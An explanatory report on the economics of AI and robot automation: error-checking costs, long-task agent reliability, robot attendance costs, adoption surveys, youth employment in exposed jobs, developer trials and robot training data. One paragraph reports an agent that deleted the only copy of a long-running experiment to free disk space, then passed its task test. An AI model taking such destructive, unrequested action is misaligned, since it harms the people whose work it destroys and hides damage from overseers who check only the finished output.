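(average time to find an error) / (cost of missing it − cost of fixing it)

If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, a draft is worth checking only while its chance of containing an error is above 0.85%. The best policy is to check each draft for about 12 minutes when the model's error rate is 10%, and for less than a minute when it is 1%. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the checker spends less time on the better model's drafts. Quality starts to improve only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops.

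To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, a firm would have to check 352 drafts of that kind of work and find no errors. This simplified calculation assumes that a draft contains at most one serious error and that the checker knows the error rate. The second assumption matters a good deal. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer let none through. When told that the rate was 3%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, because it usually didn't check. People may behave differently, but they rarely know the true error rate either.

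### Why long tasks are harder to hand over

Long tasks give a machine more chances to go wrong, just as a long list of requirements does. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability s, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, then

p = sⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of success at each step, its chance of completing the whole task, p, is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. It falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). Handing over a $500 task of 100 steps therefore pays only if running and checking the agent costs the client no more than $183.

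The rule assumes that errors are independent and permanent. If the agent instead notices and corrects a fraction r of its errors, the chance that a step leaves no lasting error is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r). An agent that corrects 30% of its errors completes 50% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%. An agent that corrects 90% of its errors completes 90% of the tasks, the same as one that makes a tenth as many errors and corrects none. The client could then spend up to $452.

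Real agents seem closer to the lower figure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Errors were also far from independent, since a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

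Recovery depended on the task and the feedback available. Software agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment's responses exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but got stuck because they lacked such feedback. Success per step is therefore a poor guide to which long tasks a firm can hand over. Two tasks with the same number of steps and the same error rate can have very different values of p if only one of them reveals errors in time.

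Whether handing over a task pays also depends on how errors cluster. At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more runs error-free than errors scattered at random. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law. Its evidence suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

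Researchers have also tried to infer the risk per step from how success falls with task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute that a person would need for the task, so each agent has a half-life. Ord has since withdrawn this hypothesis and concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

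Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. If half of all tasks are safe and the other half carry a 50% risk of failure every hour, an agent completes 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The second hour then appears to carry a risk of only 17%, compared with 25% for the first, although no task gets safer as it proceeds. In Zhao's experiments on an artificial task, asking two models for twice as many steps made them less accurate even on the first steps. If the same happens in real work, a firm that tests an agent on short pieces of a job will overestimate how well it does the whole job.

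Another way to raise p is to run the agent several times and keep the best attempt. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to choose among runs, which raised success on a set of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. On a $500 task, that gain is worth $42, so extra runs would pay off at $1 each but not at $50 each.

Some damage doesn't show up in p. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room. It then completed its task and passed the test. This damage belongs under e × c in the formula, and a client who checks only the finished product won't find it.

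### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot that fails usually stops and waits for help, so the cost of its failures is mostly the wages of the person who attends to it. Suppose a warehouse robot attempts 1,000 picks an hour, counting the time it spends stopped, and each failure takes an attendant two minutes to fix. If 99% of picks succeed, the robot needs help ten times an hour, which takes 20 minutes, so one attendant can look after three robots. If the success rate rises to 99.9%, the robot needs help only once an hour, and one attendant can look after 30. These are upper limits, because robots sometimes stop at the same time and some then have to wait.

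Robots with nearly identical success rates can therefore differ tenfold in attendance costs. Roboticists interviewed by Epoch AI put the reliability of warehouse picking robots at over 99% and possibly 99.9%, a range that spans this tenfold difference. Robots controlled by newer, more general AI models need help much more often. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents one such model from Tommoro Robotics, reports an average of 137 seconds between interventions in a one-hour logistics trial, or about 26 an hour. Even if each intervention took only 30 seconds, an attendant could cover no more than four robots.

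The robot itself can be cheap by the hour. Suppose one costs $100,000 and runs 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for four years. That is 24,000 hours at about $4.17 each. If it works at a quarter of human speed, it needs four hours to do one hour of human work, which then costs about $16.70. These inputs are illustrative, but Epoch AI also uses a 20-hour day to show how robots can make up for being slow. It says typical robots are three to ten times slower than people.

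| Illustrative case | Price | Hours over four years | Speed compared with a person | Cost per robot-hour | Cost per human-hour of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $100,000 | 24,000 | One quarter | $4.17 | $16.70 |
| Slower robot | $100,000 | 24,000 | One tenth | $4.17 | $41.70 |
| One eight-hour shift, 250 days a year | $100,000 | 8,000 | One quarter | $12.50 | $50.00 |
| Expensive but fast robot | $400,000 | 24,000 | Equal | $16.70 | $16.70 |

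The last case resembles Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers. Epoch AI gives an estimated price of $300,000 to $500,000 and says it appears to work faster than people. It costs no more per unit of output than a slow robot at a quarter of the price. Hours of use matter just as much, because a business with work for only one shift a day pays three times as much per hour for the same machine as a business that runs it for three. This favours large warehouses over small workshops.

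Paying an attendant to help the robot when it stops adds to its cost. If a person also makes 1,000 picks an hour and an attendant costs $30 an hour, help adds $10 to each human-hour of output at 99% reliability and $1 at 99.9%. The robot's speed doesn't change these amounts, because a slower robot makes fewer picks and stops less often. In the base case, the robot and its attendant together cost $26.70 per human-hour of output at 99% reliability and $17.70 at 99.9%. The robot therefore saves $3.30 or $12.30 compared with a worker who also costs $30 an hour, but those savings have to cover maintenance and integration, the work of fitting the robot into the warehouse. If integration cost as much as the robot, it would add another $16.70 and turn both savings into losses.

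### Upfront costs and the size of the firm

Software can have high integration costs too. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of these costs for computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in O\*NET that computer vision could in principle do, such as inspecting products for defects, and surveyed people familiar with the work about how accurate the software had to be. They then estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to reach that accuracy and running it for five years, and compared this with the pay of the workers who do the task in firms of different sizes.

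One example is a bakery where five bakers each spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save $14,000 a year in wages, or about $64,000 over five years after discounting future savings at 5% a year. A full system costs $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. Even a minimal version, with free data and computing and only a small engineering team, would cost about $720,000 over five years. At these costs, a firm would need about 55 bakers to justify the minimal system and about 220 to justify the full one.

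Svanberg and colleagues found that, across the economy, the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for exposed vision tasks. All exposed vision tasks made up 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, so the ones worth automating made up about 0.4%. The estimate is sensitive to some weak inputs. The engineering costs come from a single case study, and the researchers had to extrapolate costs for the roughly 40% of tasks that require an accuracy above 95%, because they had no cost data at that level. Varying one cost assumption at a time never raised the 23% share above 33%.

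Cheaper computing since then changes the result very little because, under the study's assumptions, running the software cost at most $800 a year for each full-time worker it replaced. Engineering and data cost more, and general-purpose models could reduce both expenses if they can do a task without special training. As a rough guide to the effect, 49% of exposed wages would be worth automating in the bare-bones case. With one system serving the whole economy, the share would be 88%.

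Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general-purpose models would get that far, partly because firms keep much of the necessary data to themselves. One manufacturer they studied wanted software to identify its parts from customers' photographs, and no outside model would have seen enough of those parts. They expected most progress to come from falling system costs. If costs halved every year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, but if costs fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating by 2042. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by some of the same researchers, describes the likely result as an initial burst of automation, followed by a slower phase that depends on lower costs or new business models.

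Four of the researchers later dropped the assumption that a system must take over a whole task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), firms can choose a cheaper, less accurate system and keep people for the rest of the task. When each firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of exposed pay is worth automating, including 8.4 percentage points through partial automation. The total rises to 96.7% when all the firms in a narrowly defined industry share a system. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 23% estimate because the two studies model costs differently.

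Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, because the last few points of accuracy cost so much. Their results support this for systems built by single firms. But when the whole economy uses one system, full automation accounts for 95.8% of exposed pay and partial automation for less than 4%, because so many users share the cost of those last few points. This assumes that the same system suits every firm with the task, and that finding customers and adapting the system to each of them costs nothing extra. The realistic balance lies between the single-firm and economy-wide cases, and depends on how much work each new customer requires.

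For office work, developers of general-purpose models already spread the cost of training over a very large number of users, so each user's share is small. But each user still pays for checking the output, which on GDPval's tasks cost more than 100 times as much as running GPT-5.

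## How far AI is used at work

Even a reliable, cheap machine does no work until somebody decides to use it. Asking people is the simplest way to find out how many have done so.

### Surveys of firms and workers

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. From December 2025 to early May 2026, 17% to 20% said they had, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, reporting on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. By December the share was a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

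Earlier figures are not comparable because, until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A builder who used a chatbot only for invoices could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it is higher when weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. In August 2026, *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* showed use ranging from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. Use is far higher in information, finance and professional services than in agriculture, transport and construction, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial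 Intelligence*, which uses national Census data.

Workers report more AI use than their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that report using AI with a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of the difference arises because workers are concentrated in large firms. Some employees may also use a chatbot without telling the person who completes their firm's Census form.

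None of these surveys measures how much work AI does. A company that runs its call centre on AI and one that drafted a single letter with it both count as users. The surveys are better at showing the pace of change, which has been gradual. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports. By late 2025 their forecasts were close to the actual figures. The share of firms using AI has risen far less suddenly than scores on the Remote Labor Index.

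### What people hand over to Claude

Records of conversations with AI models give more detail about the work. Anthropic used them to build a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it in 2023 as one a language model could speed up and enough people use Claude to do it for work. Tasks that people hand over entirely get full weight, and tasks they work on with the model get half. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

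In computing and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry clerks are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations with zero observed exposure.

A task counts toward the 33% once it appears often enough in Claude's traffic, even if most people in the occupation still do it themselves, so the figure is not the share of computing work that Claude does. The half weight also gives credit for tasks that a person is still doing. Both features push the figure above the deployed automation share, but it leaves out every other company's models, so it isn't a strict upper limit.

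Observed exposure correlates with forecast employment growth, an advantage over the older theoretical ratings, which alone show no such relationship. For every additional ten percentage points of observed exposure in an occupation, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts 0.6 points less employment growth over the decade to 2034. However, the forecasters may have been looking at the same early signs of use as Anthropic.

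Whether a conversation counts as automation or augmentation depends on how the user and the model divide the work. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) describes two patterns of automation. In a directive conversation, the user asks for an output such as a translation and takes the result. In a feedback loop, the user might ask Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, iterates on a task or gets feedback from Claude. Feedback loops and iteration are hard to tell apart, so a small change in how the classifier separates them could reclassify many conversations.

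Automation and augmentation are about equally common on Claude's website and apps. Automation had become more common by August 2025, but augmentation was more common again by November. Businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface automate much more. Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automation in 2025.

How much people delegate to AI depends on the product as well as the user. People who ask for a blog post or article in a chat typically go through 13 rounds, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for agents, has a single human prompt. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A gap remained when both groups used the same model, but people who choose an agent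 tool may already be more willing to delegate.

These records end when the conversation does, so if a lawyer asks for a contract clause, then rewrites it and throws half of it away, the log still shows automation. The logs also don't show whether the person would otherwise have done the task, paid somebody else to do it or left it undone. Anthropic also infers an occupation from the task, which can mislead. In its survey of about 9,700 regular users, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers mostly use Claude for other kinds of work.

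Respondents to that survey thought AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. But about 30% of them work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of all US workers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing many people, employment should fall in the jobs where AI can do the most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a fall in the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The records cover millions of workers each month up to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% from late 2022, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%.

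Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in employment across occupations within the same firm in the same month, to rule out the possibility that exposed jobs were concentrated in struggling firms. Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs still showed a relative decline of 16%. The comparison removes only shocks that affect all of a firm's occupations equally, so a company that froze hiring of junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI would still add to that figure.

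Two findings are consistent with AI causing the decline. It was confined to occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, while young workers' employment grew in those where use is most augmentative. Exposure scores didn't predict young workers' employment before language models were in wide use, even during the pandemic. Pay barely changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people.

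The gap has since widened. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 firms that use ADP and reports these annual growth rates from November 2022 to April 2026:

| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

Over the whole period, the bottom row amounts to a rise of about 7% in the least exposed jobs and a fall of about 12% in the most exposed, which leaves the most exposed jobs about 18% behind the least exposed.

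A fall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI can be serious for them but almost invisible in national figures. In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, and workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations made up 38.3%. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, about 2.8% of all workers were both young and highly exposed. An 18% shortfall in that group would lower total employment by half a percent.

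This arithmetic resolves some of the apparent conflict with studies that find little or no effect on employment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports no significant change in employment or unemployment over three years in occupations whose exposure to AI rose more than that of similar occupations. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds little effect on unemployment, and higher earnings in exposed occupations. Anthropic also found no clear rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but its method could not detect differences smaller than about one percentage point.

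Unemployment figures can also miss AI's effect if firms are hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. A graduate who can't find a first job may stay at university or take another kind of job. Anthropic counted new job starts instead and found that, since ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 had entered exposed occupations at a rate averaging 14% below the 2022 level. The result was only just statistically significant, and older workers showed no such drop.

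Denmark allows a stricter test because researchers there can link workers to their employers and to their use of AI. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, then matched the answers to government employment records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little change in pay in the United States, and the decline they reported was in the number of young people employed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

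In a 2026 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This is evidence against AI as the cause, because if AI were responsible, firms that promote it should be the first to cut junior jobs. Another study that the Lab reviews, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, did find such a difference in the United States, where junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

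Both results could be right, because encouraging staff to use a chatbot is different from adopting AI to do junior work. Danish employees may also use chatbots whether or not their employers encourage it, which would make the comparison less informative. Alternatively, something other than AI may be reducing junior hiring in both countries. Lambert and Schindler, also in the Lab's review, argue that exposure to remote work explains the fall in junior hiring, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the fall after excluding occupations that people can do remotely.

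The timing also makes AI look like a poor explanation for the start of the decline, in late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and few firms could have reorganised around it. Tucker, whom the Lab also cites, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) both find that some of the trends may have started before then. AI is a better explanation for the continued fall in 2025 and 2026, by which time models could do much more of a junior programmer's work.

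The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks 12 national indicators of transformation, which it defines as explosive growth in which machines replace labour so well that accumulating more of them drives growth by itself. A country could lose many office jobs without meeting that definition. As of May 2026, seven indicators showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, is in line with recent years. One of the two indicators showing strong evidence is the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital, but that share was already rising long before language models existed.

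Workers also report few job changes linked to AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had moved into a role that AI created and 9% had received a promotion linked to it. The poll leaves out anyone who lost a job and hadn't found another.

Freelancers might feel the effects earlier than employees, since a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, reported shifting demand and larger budgets for projects involving AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. AI-related postings offered 52% more for fixed-price projects than other postings in the same line of work and month, but hourly rates were only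 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts also involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore seem to reflect larger projects more than higher hourly pay.

These are differences between types of project, so they don't show that AI raised anyone's income. They also describe only work that clients still post. A client who designs a logo with ChatGPT doesn't appear in comparisons of budgets or hours, and the Remote Labor Index would lead one to expect that kind of replacement.

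### Programmers who thought they were faster

People use AI more in programming than in any other occupation, and programming also has the best evidence on whether AI saves time. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%.

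In early 2025, even experts couldn't tell whether the AI tool was helping them with their own work. Waiting for a model and correcting its output may feel easier than writing code, which is some benefit, but a firm that relied on its staff's impressions would have mistaken a loss in productivity for a gain.

A second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, had results more favourable to AI. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without it. One avoided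 submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI saves 4% of the 70 hours submitted to the trial but would save half of the 30 hours held back. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, while the true saving would be about 18%. METR notes, however, that this seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

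Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so the time spent on one task is a poor measure of how much they finished in a day. METR concluded in February 2026 that newer models do speed developers up materially, which seems right, though the size of the gain is unknown. The refusal to work without AI is weaker evidence of a speedup than it looks, because people can like a tool for other reasons. One developer was torn about joining the second trial because "I really like using AI".

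### Why useful tools spread slowly

Even when AI saves employees time, a firm's costs and output may not change. If AI saves each member of a five-person team one day a week, the firm gains a full week of labour, but it is spread across five people. To lower costs or raise output, a manager has to give four people the work of five or find something useful for the team to do with the spare days. Redesigning jobs in this way may take a year, although employees can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

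A model could do some other tasks but isn't allowed to, or isn't connected to the systems it needs. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, yet Anthropic hadn't observed Claude doing it. The language part of the task is easy, but the model would need access to patients' records and the pharmacy's ordering system. The law also requires a licensed person to authorise many refills, and somebody is liable if the dose is wrong. Anthropic lists legal constraints, software requirements and human verification among the likely reasons that use falls short of what models could do.

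Better models remove only some of these obstacles. A more accurate model needs less checking, but it still can't hold a medical licence. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) says that an occupation may survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers may want to deal with a person and institutions may need an accountable human. Lower prices could also raise demand enough for employment in an industry to grow.

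Much of what a job requires is also not written down. Anthropic's survey asked people what share of their tasks AI could do, and those with at least 15 years' experience gave answers about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. Respondents most often named judgement and knowledge of the situation as things AI would never be able to do. They may be overestimating their own abilities, but the pattern matches the payroll data, in which beginners are doing worse than before and experienced workers aren't. It also matches Epoch AI's tests, in which models did worst when they had to infer the organisation's standards from examples.

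### The precedent of factory electrification

Economists often compare this delay with the spread of electric motors. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how slowly American factories changed. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts could drive them.

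The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant rebuilding the factory, which made little sense while the old one still earned money. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only around half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about four decades after the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s.

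Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations, laws and habits determine how quickly AI is adopted, so its economic effects will take decades even if the models improve quickly. They note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. On this view, giving every employee a chatbot without reorganising the work is like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor but keeping the old drive shafts.

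Others think companies can skip much of the rebuilding if they use AI agents. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts "drop-in remote workers", agents that a company could add much as it adds staff, without changing its systems first. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't rearrange a factory, such an agent could read a company's existing documents, use its existing software and take instructions in plain language. Aschenbrenner expects adoption to jump suddenly once models can do this, because companies will no longer have to do the work of integrating weaker models.

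Software development so far supports this view. Developers adopted coding agents widely within 2025, and by the end of that year some of METR's study participants wouldn't work without them. But conditions in software were unusually favourable. The code and much of its documentation were already in a form a model could read, tests caught many of the errors, and developers could choose their own tools without a licence or a manager's approval. A hospital has few of these advantages, and an agent that can operate its software still needs permission to use it and a doctor to take responsibility for the result.

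Agents will therefore probably shorten delays from connecting systems and redesigning software, but do much less about delays from licensing and liability. The time saved will vary by occupation. The Census survey can't settle the dispute, because it counts a firm with a single chatbot subscription as a user, and the firm's answer wouldn't change if it handed half its work to agents. Repeated measurements of the share of working hours that involve AI would be much more informative. Under Aschenbrenner's view, that share should soon jump in office work generally, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to rise slowly outside a few fields like programming.

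## Why handling objects is hard for machines to learn

AI models can often do an office task before anyone lets them. In manual work, the usual obstacle is that most robots can't yet do the task well enough to be worth adopting. The hard part is manipulation, which means grasping, moving, inserting or reshaping objects. A robot that can easily cross a room may still be unable to clear a table. Roboticists blame a shortage of training data, the physics of contact, crude hands with little sense of touch, and how slowly robots practice in the real world. Far better AI would help a great deal with some of these problems and very little with others.

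### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learn from text that people had written for other purposes. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. A training example for a robot typically pairs what its cameras see with the movement it should make next, and hardly anyone recorded such pairs until companies began paying for them.

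In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, estimated the shortage of robot training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Text alone gives a similar figure. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, or fragments of words, and 20 trillion tokens come to about 15 trillion words, which would take 114,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a ChatGPT-sized dataset for robots would take about 100,000 years.

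But recording can go faster if many people do it at once. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which 438,000 people could record in one year of full-time work. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to have up to 600,000 people film 10 million hours of real-life activity within two years, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). That is two thirds of the roughly 15 million hours it would take, by the same arithmetic, to read the text used to train OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3.

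The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of handling things, although nobody knows how the two compare as training data. Many robot models start from a vision-language model that can already recognise a mug, so they may need much less data than a language model did. Goldberg's figure is therefore a poor basis for forecasts, though it does show how little robot data existed in 2025.

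Datasets have grown quickly. Around 2023, the largest research datasets held a few tens of hours, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports that the startup Physical Intelligence then collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model. By November 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA had a million hours of video in which it had tracked people's heads and hands, and had released a tenth of it (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). A million hours is 114 years, so by hours alone the gap has shrunk from 100,000-fold to less than 900-fold. But NVIDIA's recordings show human hands, and a robot has to learn to move its own hands.

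### Where more data could come from

The traditional method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. A model then learns to predict the operator's next movement from what the robot sees. The recordings match the robot's body exactly, but every hour requires a robot and an operator, who often can't feel what the robot is touching. A single task can take hundreds of hours of recording. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi collected 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels. Many recordings are also unusable. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, collected 90,000 hours from 20 kinds of robot and kept 50,000.

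Wearable devices let people collect training data without a robot. The startup Generalist gives people pincers that record their movements and what they see as they work, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Xiaomi uses handheld grippers with cameras in much the same way. People work faster with the pincers than they do when controlling a robot remotely. The pincers resemble a robot's gripper, so the movements transfer fairly well, but the model must still learn to control a particular robot arm.

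Video of people working is cheaper still. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg doesn't expect software to recover precise finger movements from ordinary footage in the foreseeable future. Companies therefore film new material with head-mounted cameras. 易 reports that one Chinese clothing factory pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear them. NVIDIA used more than 400,000 hours of such video to raise its GR00T 2 model's average progress through 72 tasks from 50% to 70%. But video doesn't record force, and human hands differ from robot hands. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports that EgoScale, another project that reported gains from human video, also needed matched recordings of people and robots.

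Robots already at work can supply training data that matches their hardware, at little extra cost. Over four years, Ambi's sorting machines together recorded 22 years of data while handling more than 100 million parcels. Goldberg proposes starting with such narrow jobs, making the robots reliable enough to sell through conventional engineering, and then moving to similar tasks. But the data lacks variety because sorting machines handle only parcels, and nobody can collect data from general-purpose robots until they exist.

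| Source | Example | Years of non-stop recording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | LingBot-VLA, 20,000 hours | 2 | Needs a robot and an operator |
| Robots at work | Ambi | 22 | Little variety |
| Wearable grippers | Generalist, 500,000 hours | 57 | Model must still learn to control the robot's arm |
| Video of people | NVIDIA, 1 million hours | 114 | No forces, and human hands |
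| Simulation | No fixed limit | – | Inaccurate contact |

### What more data has achieved

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It reported that errors followed a power law:

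L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next movement on a task, D is the amount of data in its general training, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion, so progress is predictable but can require far more data. If α were 0.1, for example, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much.

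Generalist's next model, GEN-1, followed in April 2026. Its general training used half a million hours of data from wearable devices and none from robots. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), Generalist reports average success of 19% without general training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. The extra general training data doesn't explain all of the improvement, because GEN-1 also had better algorithms and learned from its own attempts. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%.

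*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment. Xiaomi trained copies of one model on different amounts of data from its handheld grippers, gave each the same further training on robots, and tested them on four household tasks in rooms they had never seen. Success rose from 26% with no gripper data to 53% with 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. The company's full dataset has over 100,000 hours, but limited computing power kept it from repeating the experiment at that size. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend for LingBot-VLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its success on 25 tasks kept rising as teleoperated data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of a plateau.

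More data helps, but how much more is needed depends on what the robot has to do. Xiaomi's failure rate fell from 47% to 25% as training data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, a drop of about a fifth with each doubling. If that trend continued, reaching 1% would take another 15 doublings, or about 800 million hours. That this is close to Goldberg's 876 million is a coincidence, since the trend rests on only four tasks, and Generalist reached the same failure rate with far less data by practising each task on the robot. But that practice has to be repeated for every new task. The data gap is therefore small for a robot that packs one kind of phone at a fixed bench, but may be enormous for one meant to tidy any home as soon as it arrives.

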